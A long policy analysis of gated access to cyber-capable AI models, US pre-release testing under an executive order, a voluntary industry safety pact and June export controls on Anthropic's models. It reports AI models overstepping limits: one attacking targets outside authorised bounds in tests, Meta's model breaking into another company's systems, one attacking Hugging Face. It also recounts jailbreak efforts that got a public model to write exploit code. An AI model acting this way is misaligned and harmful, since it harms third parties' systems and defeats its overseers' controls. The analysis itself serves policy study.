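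The cyber models that followed have been harder to get. GPT-5.5-Cyber began as a limited preview on 7 May, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). In August the company released GPT-5.6-Cyber and split its programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for authorised attacks. In tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of requests for advanced work, such as linking several exploits together, while the public GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5%. The version for Blue customers answered 2%, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported. Passing the checks for Blue therefore gave customers almost no extra help with these requests, which OpenAI reserves for Red.

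GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, is a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI trained to find vulnerabilities and prove that they are exploitable. OpenAI rates both models Critical. Because a model that refuses less may also do more damage by mistake, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets a researcher has authorised. In OpenAI's test with exposed systems as bait, the model went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs without safety instructions (about seven in 10,000), compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions, it never did (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research*).

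OpenAI's current terms resemble Anthropic's. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and must be at least 18, pay for a plan, verify their identity and log in with a physical security key. Existing users had until 1 October to meet the security requirements or lose access. Red is for businesses. It includes GPT-5.6-Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval and by default accepts requests only from networks OpenAI has approved. According to OpenAI, Blue customers get fewer refusals on several models, but Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra keep their ordinary safeguards for everyone below Red. An administrator must enable the reduced safeguards before they take effect.

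OpenAI forbids customers from reselling access or from testing systems without the owner's permission, and a purchase does not guarantee approval. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* also lists monitoring and legal attestations as controls. Security companies that want to serve clients must use a separate partner programme, which began in June with GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

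Google has also started to stagger its releases. Riley notes that it put vetted defenders first when it launched Gemini 4 Argon in September.

| Form of access | Current examples | Who can get it | Main checks | What the user may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded public version | Fable 5.2; GPT-6.2 Astra with standard safeguards | Ordinary customers | No cyber vetting; automatic safeguards on requests | Review and patch code |
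| Results only | Claude Security | Anthropic's enterprise customers | Limits built into the product | Receive findings and suggested patches |
| Verified defence | Defense Access; Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity, account security, purpose | Analyse malware, respond to incidents, check vulnerabilities |
| Authorised attack | Red Team Access; Daybreak Red | Organisations | Stronger verification and access controls | Develop exploits, test systems by attacking them |
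| Separately approved | Specialized Access; GPT-6 Cyber | Few organisations | Review with the US government at Anthropic; extra model approval at OpenAI | Test critical systems; use OpenAI's most capable cyber model |

### How long the head start lasts

The argument for these limits depends on four claims: defenders get the best models first, they use the time to repair software, attackers have nothing as good in the meantime, and the safeguards on the public version hold.

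Defenders do get a head start, but its length depends heavily on who they are. It ended roughly in November, when Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a rough equal of Mythos 5, became available to download. By then Glasswing's first members had worked with a Mythos model for about seven months, and those who joined in June for about five. Companies that could only have their code scanned through Claude Security had two or three months. A security team that waited until October, when the verification programme first included Mythos, had one or two months at most, although it received a newer version than the one Kimi had matched.

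Critics of controlled access object that open-weight models will catch up anyway. The developers agree, and treat this as the reason to hurry. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the Mythos class within six to twelve months, some perhaps without safeguards. Moonshot had one slightly sooner. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) likewise argues for giving defenders the tools before attackers use AI at scale. Even a short head start is useful for work that lasts, such as repairing flaws, which stay repaired when the next open model appears. The objection is much stronger against a plan that relies on keeping the model scarce for years.

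### Whether defenders use the time

Glasswing's members found many flaws, but Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching them. Early access to a model does not shorten the eleven days the mortgage bank needs to install a patch.

Firefox is an example of a good outcome. An early research campaign with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the browser that Mozilla, its maker, rated as high severity. Riley reports that Mozilla has since shipped fixes for many of them. But Mozilla has paid engineers and a direct way to send updates to users, and the two volunteers in the hypothetical case have neither.

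O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, welcomes a head start for large vendors. His main complaint is that those vendors build on open-source projects without corporate budgets, whose volunteer maintainers are left to deal with whatever the new tools discover. AI developers have responded mainly with subsidies. Anthropic gave $4 million in direct donations to open-source security organisations through Glasswing, and in August announced $35 million in credits for groups that help maintainers scan and patch their projects. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites maintainers, nonprofits and critical infrastructure organisations to seek subsidised access. Credits pay for computing, which helps if the model can sort the reports and draft the patches. But a maintainer still has to decide whether to trust the result, and the donations that could pay for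 that person's time are much smaller.

### What attackers have in the meantime

An attacker who cannot apply for a restricted model might steal an approved customer's login. Much of the detail in the terms addresses this risk. Anyone who copies a permanent API key can use the model as the customer, so Anthropic makes the keys expire and will soon ban them, while OpenAI requires physical security keys and approved networks. A limit of 25 or 75 users also leaves fewer accounts to steal and fewer employees who might misuse them. The first October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also identifies the risk that a government could compel an approved organisation to hand over its access.

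Many criminals do not need the best model. The intruder in the Mexican case used ordinary subscriptions, which were enough against weak defences. Restricting Mythos could at most have prevented attacks that older models could not carry out, such as finding and linking zero-days in well-protected software.

The restricted models also have less of an advantage over those on general sale than they did in April. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 81.3% on a test called CVE Rediscovery, ahead of the restricted Mythos 5.1 at 78.3%. Irregular found that GPT-6 Cyber was better than Astra at long tasks with many steps but otherwise broadly comparable. OpenAI maintains that the cyber version is better at most tasks. Developers now mostly restrict what customers may ask, while the underlying ability is on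 general sale. An attacker who can get past the safeguards therefore has little reason to break into a restricted programme.

### Whether the public version's safeguards hold

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone. A week later, on 9 June, it released Fable 5 and called its safeguards robust enough for general use. The first statement may have been a cautious description of work that was nearly finished, but outsiders had no good way to judge what had changed.

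Before release, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for almost any request. They found none in over 1,000 hours. An external partner also sent the model single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known tricks, and the model complied with none. AISI, however, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial period of testing. Anthropic added that it had seen no successful jailbreaks of its production system on complex, realistic tasks, which is a narrower claim than having seen none.

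Worry about jailbreaks was also a reason for the US export order that soon followed. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* reported that security experts had similar doubts at the launch.

Anthropic does not promise to stop every jailbreak and thinks doing so is probably impossible. It aims to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it can notice an attacker before the damage spreads. This seems the right standard, since an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts leaves a record of each one. But the safeguards then depend on monitoring, and outsiders cannot easily check how quickly the company notices attacks.

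Stricter safeguards also block more legitimate work, because proving that a flaw is dangerous takes much the same reasoning as exploiting it. Anthropic admitted that it had set Fable's classifiers to catch some harmless requests. Verification is supposed to give professionals access to blocked capabilities, but neither company lets individuals apply for the tier that covers exploit development, so even skilled, honest and fully identified independent researchers must join an organisation first.

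### Who chooses the defenders

Selective access gives AI companies influence over which security firms can compete. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes these companies as a new centre of power in an industry where talent, data and infrastructure used to determine which firms led. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products to other companies, were Glasswing launch partners, so rivals outside the programme had to compete without the same model.

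Anthropic may turn an organisation away if the organisation's main business is not cyber defence, if Anthropic cannot confirm its identity, or if the laws where it operates create a risk that access will pass to others. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These criteria are sensible, but they leave a great deal to the judgment of Anthropic, which also sells the product.

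*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, by the security practitioner Helton, compares verification with the identity checks banks must make on new customers. The comparison supports checking users, since few people think a bank should open anonymous accounts. It also shows a weakness in these programmes, because American law holds banks responsible for failing to know their customers, while Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the programmes' terms themselves and can change them.

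The developers reply that they want many more users. OpenAI said in April that it aimed to make its tools "as widely available as possible while preventing misuse". Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, and its published tiers are an improvement on an invitation-only list. It also shares the decision on who gets Specialized Access with the US government. That partly answers the complaint that a private company decides alone, but it is less reassuring to a bank or central bank outside the United States.

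### Warnings as advertising

When a developer calls its model too dangerous to sell, it also advertises the model's abilities, which raises the suspicion that the warning is partly marketing. The quick general release of GPT-5.5 gives that suspicion some basis, as does Anthropic's decision to put the Mythos class on general sale after two months. Anthropic replies that it had said from the start that it hoped to release such abilities once the safeguards were ready.

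OpenAI's conduct is better evidence of the reasons for these limits than either company's statements. It had a commercial interest in showing that Anthropic's limits were excessive, and for a while it seems to have argued that they were. By 30 April TechCrunch was running the headline "After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too", which the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) lists among its sources. The restrictions have since grown more elaborate, and both companies have lost customers, faced delays and used staff time because of them. This makes it less likely that OpenAI was just copying a successful sales tactic, though it remains possible.

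Falling prices also fit badly with a strategy of restricting access to charge more. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Mythos 5 cost $10 and $50 in June. Mythos 5.2 is more capable than Mythos Preview and starts at $8 and $40, about a third of the price.

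## Voluntary US government testing before release

An American developer can show the US government a model before release through two formally voluntary channels. The older one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department that has agreements with individual companies. President Donald Trump created the other with Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which covers only hacking ability and gives the lead role to the Treasury and the security agencies. The government has kept the second channel's detailed rules secret, though they help determine which banks get a powerful new model early.

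### CAISI's agreements

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began under the Biden administration as the AI Safety Institute. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* recounts that Biden's officials made voluntary testing arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump's officials renamed the institute and renegotiated the arrangements. On 5 May 2026, four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Chris Fall had just become CAISI's director, replacing Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who reportedly lost the job after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

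The agreements let government evaluators test a model before and after its public release. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often provide a version with weakened safeguards or none. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the tests can run on classified systems, so CAISI can presumably use secret material that private testers would not see, such as details of how foreign intelligence services break into networks.

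NIST's announcement gives no results from the 40 evaluations and describes any resulting product improvements as voluntary. The Washington Examiner noted that officials were not blocking releases, though their reviews could affect how and when a model comes out.

In late June the White House was pressing Meta to submit its models for testing, as OpenAI, Google and others had done, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026). Meta later attended a White House briefing on the second channel and signed a safety pledge in September, but neither is a testing agreement with CAISI.

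### Section 3 of the executive order

Section 3 of the White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covers testing. It gave the Treasury secretary and the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the process. The NSA is the government's electronic intelligence agency, and CISA protects civilian networks. The order also deals with repairing software and prosecuting criminals.

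Clause (a) requires these officials to develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Read strictly, that phrase refers to setting the threshold, which leaves open who decides whether a particular model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) treats both decisions as the NSA director's, and most press accounts assume the same. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company isn't guaranteed to see its own model's results.

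Clause (b) calls for a voluntary framework, designed together with AI developers. A developer could ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the two would choose together. The partners' early access is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Any government access is subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.

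The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, correctly reads the clause as giving the government access to a model up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. The public may have to wait much longer. Many reports get this timing wrong. For example, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) counts the 30 days back from public release. The word "other" in the clause suggests that the government regards itself as the first trusted partner. Thirty days is a maximum, so a one-week review would also fit the text.

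Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the administration could not have created a licensing system through the order anyway, because that would need a basis in statute and the order cites none. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* finds the clause at odds with the rest of the section, since a government benchmark for when a model becomes dangerous is exactly what a mandatory system would need. The clause does not limit the government's other powers, including the export controls it used against Anthropic's models later that month.

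### How the two channels relate

In its May announcement, NIST described CAISI as the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI. The order Trump signed four weeks later does not mention CAISI. It includes NIST's director, through the commerce secretary, among the officials to be consulted on the new process as a whole, but not among those the NSA director should consult about the threshold.

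The two channels have different purposes, at least in principle. CAISI tests for abilities that matter to national security in general, under agreements negotiated with each company, and its tests do not put a model into any legal category. The order covers only hacking, and its benchmark produces a designation that leads to early government access and a list of approved partners. CAISI could supply the NSA with evidence, since it already runs classified tests and works with experts from across government. But the order does not require the NSA to use CAISI's results, and a developer could end up giving the same model to both.

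The shift from a civilian testing body to an intelligence agency has critics in Congress. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argues that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). The case for the NSA is that it knows far more than NIST about attacking well-defended networks, and that a benchmark built on that knowledge could hardly be made public.

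### The framework nobody published

An official confirmed to Reuters on 3 August that the White House had finished the framework on time, but would not describe the tests, the measures they use or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had visited the White House the week before to discuss the tests and his company's upcoming models.

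On 4 August, officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini's sources say various smaller companies also attended, but Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) relays a Semafor report that officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of such discussions. A few small companies may have attended while most did not. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the same day, citing three sources, that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and that only participating companies would get the details.

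What outsiders know of the contents comes mainly from people who were briefed, and Nolan's account is the fullest.

| Question | Published order | Reported contents of the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk |
| At what stage? | Models "under development" | As close to launch-ready as possible |
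| Who reviews them? | NSA director determines the threshold | Officials from several parts of the administration |
| How is the model protected? | Rules on confidentiality, insider risk and use | High-security environments with detailed access logs |
| Open-weight models? | No mention | Apparently left out |

Nolan's source said the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". If so, even the companies that have read it may be unsure which of their models it covers.

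Excluding open-weight models from the review leaves a large gap, although Chinese developers were unlikely to volunteer anyway. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, who said the review "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. American developers of open models avoid a review, but they may lose customers who prefer a closed model that the government has reviewed, and some do not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

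The preference for launch-ready models also has drawbacks. Evaluators see nearly what customers will get, but only after the company has set a launch date and has the most to lose from a delay. They may never review a model that the company doesn't plan to release, such as the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

### One model's path through the process

Suppose an American company has trained a closed model called Larkspur that is unusually good at hacking. The company plans to give it to selected banks and software makers on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 May.

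The company must first work out whether Larkspur might be covered. The threshold is classified, so the company cannot check by comparing a test score with it. It can ask the government, but the order sets no time limit for an answer. The order also does not specify whether officials judge the model alone or together with the software around it.

If Larkspur is covered, the earliest date for government access under the order is 30 January, 30 days before the partners get the model. If the 30 days were mistakenly counted back from public release, the government would get it on 1 April, a month after the banks had started using it. It is not publicly known whether the company should hand over a version with safeguards, as customers will get it, or without them, as developers often do for CAISI. The company may also keep improving Larkspur in February. The order has no rule on whether an improved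 version needs a new review, although Anthropic's second version of Mythos Preview finished a simulated attack twice as often as the first.

Developers may have limited access to their own models during the review. Nolan cites an Axios report that "employees would be limited from accessing models" held in the secure environment, and she takes "employees" to mean the developer's staff. The restriction could prevent accidents like the one at Hugging Face if it applies to every copy of the model, but it would do little if it covers only the copy the government examines.

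If officials conclude at the end of February that Larkspur is too dangerous to release, the order gives them no power to extend the 30 days or stop the release. As written, it lets the company go ahead on 1 March. The order does not set a pass mark, require repairs or provide for an appeal. Under its closing provisions, it also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so the company could not use the order to challenge a designation it thought mistaken.

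The choice of partners matters most to the financial sector. The hypothetical mortgage bank wants Larkspur on 1 March so that it can search its own systems before criminals have anything similar. Another part of the order directs officials to make it easier for operators of critical infrastructure to use defensive tools, including covered models "where appropriate", and lists community banks among those operators. But there are no published criteria for becoming a trusted partner and no public way to apply. If the bank does not get access, it may never learn whether the company left it off the list or the government removed it.

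The order has no further steps after 1 March. It sets no minimum time between release to partners and release to the public, and it does not require a second review before 1 May. The company could bring the public launch forward to 2 March and still follow the order.

### How voluntary it is in practice

The government was already influencing releases before it had a framework. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organisations that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration. OpenAI objected to making such vetting permanent but accepted it in this case because it thought this was the best way to reach a wider release. It made the models generally available on 9 July. On 21 July Google said it had also given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model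 before release.

Records that the government described in a later lawsuit fit this account. They include emails and one Commerce Department letter in which the government told AI companies which trusted partners it had cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's announcement and more than five weeks before the date on the finished framework. Officials were evidently choosing partners before they had settled the rules for choosing them.

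The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, published *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day of OpenAI's announcement. The piece calls the order a de facto system of involuntary preapproval, citing GPT-5.6 and the loss of public access to Anthropic's Fable 5 earlier in June. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reaches a similar conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who expects something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach.

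"De facto licensing" fairly describes the situation in June, when one company had just lost much of its market through an export order and another then agreed to a restricted launch. A developer deciding whether to volunteer would reasonably assume that refusing could have consequences. The description applies less clearly now. GPT-5.6 went on general sale within two weeks, and there is no public case of the government punishing a company for staying out of the framework. Outsiders cannot tell whether the description still holds without knowing what the government asks of companies under the framework and what happens when they decline.

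### The dispute over secrecy

On 9 September a coalition of 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy nonprofit, led the effort with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories of ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) range from the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen to R Street and Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group. The coalition accepts that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but asks for the standards, requirements, structure and operating details.

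The coalition argues that a framework known only to the largest developers puts smaller competitors at a disadvantage, because they cannot plan for it. A small company that does not know the threshold might delay a harmless model, or learn only shortly before launch that officials expect a month's access. Large developers can also try to shape rules that their rivals have not seen. Another complaint is that secrecy hinders oversight. Congress is considering its own AI legislation and cannot easily build on a framework it has not read, and independent researchers cannot check whether the benchmark measures anything useful. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to having secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology.

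Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute could lose the early access that much of the public evidence about these models depends on.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, and said it could not reasonably separate out any part for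 release.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of records that came with the refusal. One record is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a seven-page draft of the executive order from May, which the government identified as its record on the legal authority for the framework. The other 28 are the messages to AI companies about trusted partners, the last of them from 17 September. The government said it derives the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office. It appears that the companies propose customers and the government clears them.

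The government's main reason for secrecy is that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cites a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, protections for companies' confidential business information, and the privacy of legal advice and internal deliberation. Some of these arguments are persuasive. A company could train its model to do well, or deliberately badly, on a published benchmark. A list of trusted partners would show criminals whose logins to steal. An exact threshold might reveal to a foreign government how capable American officials think a given model is.

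These reasons apply only weakly to the basic procedure. A rival would learn little of value from knowing who decides, how long a review takes, whether a new version needs another review, or how a bank can become a trusted partner. The seven pages of rules very likely contain some information of this sort that the government could release. A judge may eventually have to decide, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the government's reasons by early November. At the start of December, the refusal of 30 October was still the latest known news about the framework.

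In an October paper, the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes keeping the benchmark classified but adding federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres already work with the agencies involved, have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation acknowledges that the extra step would take time and resources.

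These centres would be independent of AI companies, but much less independent of the government. The paper recommends that the Defense Department appoint them, and the NSA is part of that department. A research centre that depends on defence contracts may hesitate to tell the NSA that its benchmark is poor. Even so, a second group of experts would probably find errors that the first missed.

The Federation's other proposal would be easier to carry out and more useful to banks. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. The mortgage bank could then see whether it might qualify and what it needed to improve, and the government would not have to name any partner or reveal any test questions.

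### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short document. Microsoft, which has a CAISI agreement, did not sign. Trump published the document as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the document the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

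The document calls for four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). First, a company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release, and should make sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Second, a separate internal team checks that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, a committee of independent board members receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

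Banks have long used a similar arrangement, in which business units manage their own risks, a separate department checks them, auditors check both, and a board committee oversees all three. But a bank supervisor can demand to see the reports and order changes, whereas the AI companies' reports go to their own boards and the document creates no new regulatory requirements.

The White House also did not announce any way of enforcing the commitments. Trump called them "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors, but Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. The FTC has pursued companies for breaking public promises to consumers, which might be the closest thing to enforcement that a voluntary pledge could have.

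Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, presented the pact as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Under the pact, the companies agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards. The text also states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

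Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the pact as a path to self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center rejects the approach, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the danger. Self-regulation is faster than legislation, since Congress is deadlocked and Trump opposes new federal AI laws. It also lets companies adjust their controls as models change. But without common standards, one company's independent audit may be far weaker than another's.

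Outside evaluators can also make mistakes. In August, Meta disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a security test. Nolan reports that the model reached the internet because Irregular, the outside firm involved in the test, had misconfigured the test environment.

The Joint Commitment goes further than the executive order in one respect. Its first layer applies during training, so it should cover models like the one that attacked Hugging Face, which a review tied to release could miss. It is unclear whether internal controls would have prevented that attack. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems.

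## Binding rules on AI developers

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to let foreigners use two of its AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone. An executive order issued ten days earlier had disclaimed any licensing of AI models. The EU, California and New York have passed laws that bind developers, and in November California sued OpenAI under laws that long predate AI.

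### The June export order

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. The department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, can use these letters to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export, without first consulting the public. The office had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed, according to a Bloomberg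 report published by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. In export law, the term means people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, and organisations incorporated abroad. An American bank would have had to shut out an engineer working in its Chicago office on a temporary visa. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so Americans lost access too.

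Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported. The letter came after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. A rule based on nationality was an odd remedy, because the method would work for anyone of any nationality who learned it.

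The two sides disagree about how serious the discovery was and how Anthropic reacted. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the method made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known, and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It later reported that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

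Anthropic seems right about the technical point, and others can repeat its test. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reported that more than 120 security and technology professionals had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Officials could still reasonably have worried about what else the method might unlock, since Britain's AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak before the launch.

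On 26 June Lutnick exempted more than 100 US companies and government agencies from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes the letter, which lists the organisations in an annex and does not mention Fable 5. Fable 5, the version with strong safeguards, therefore stayed off for four more days after Mythos 5, which lacks them, was back in use. Foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait longer. American officials had reportedly objected to one partner, a South Korean telecoms company, because they considered it too closely linked to China.

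Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with computing power for research.

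Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane objects that the department set no criteria for reimposing them and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm represented an Anthropic customer that sued over the order, so it is not neutral, but Lutnick's terms support its objection.

### Whether the order was legal

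That customer, Legion LegalTech, had employees in Canada who used Fable 5. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). As a result, no court ruled on whether giving someone access to a model is an export.

Export controls may not cover access to Fable, because a customer who sends it a question gets an answer, not the model. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to such use, which suggests its members thought the government lacked that power. Commerce may argue that a foreign company can send a model huge numbers of questions and train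 a rival on the answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because engineers can also reconstruct a program's human-readable code from the version a computer runs, yet export rules do not treat showing a foreigner that version as an export of the code.

Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 law, and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). He said the department had assessed the risk itself, and that such assessments happen at CAISI. By Anthropic's account,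 CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see what in their work justified the order.

### Voluntary testing after June

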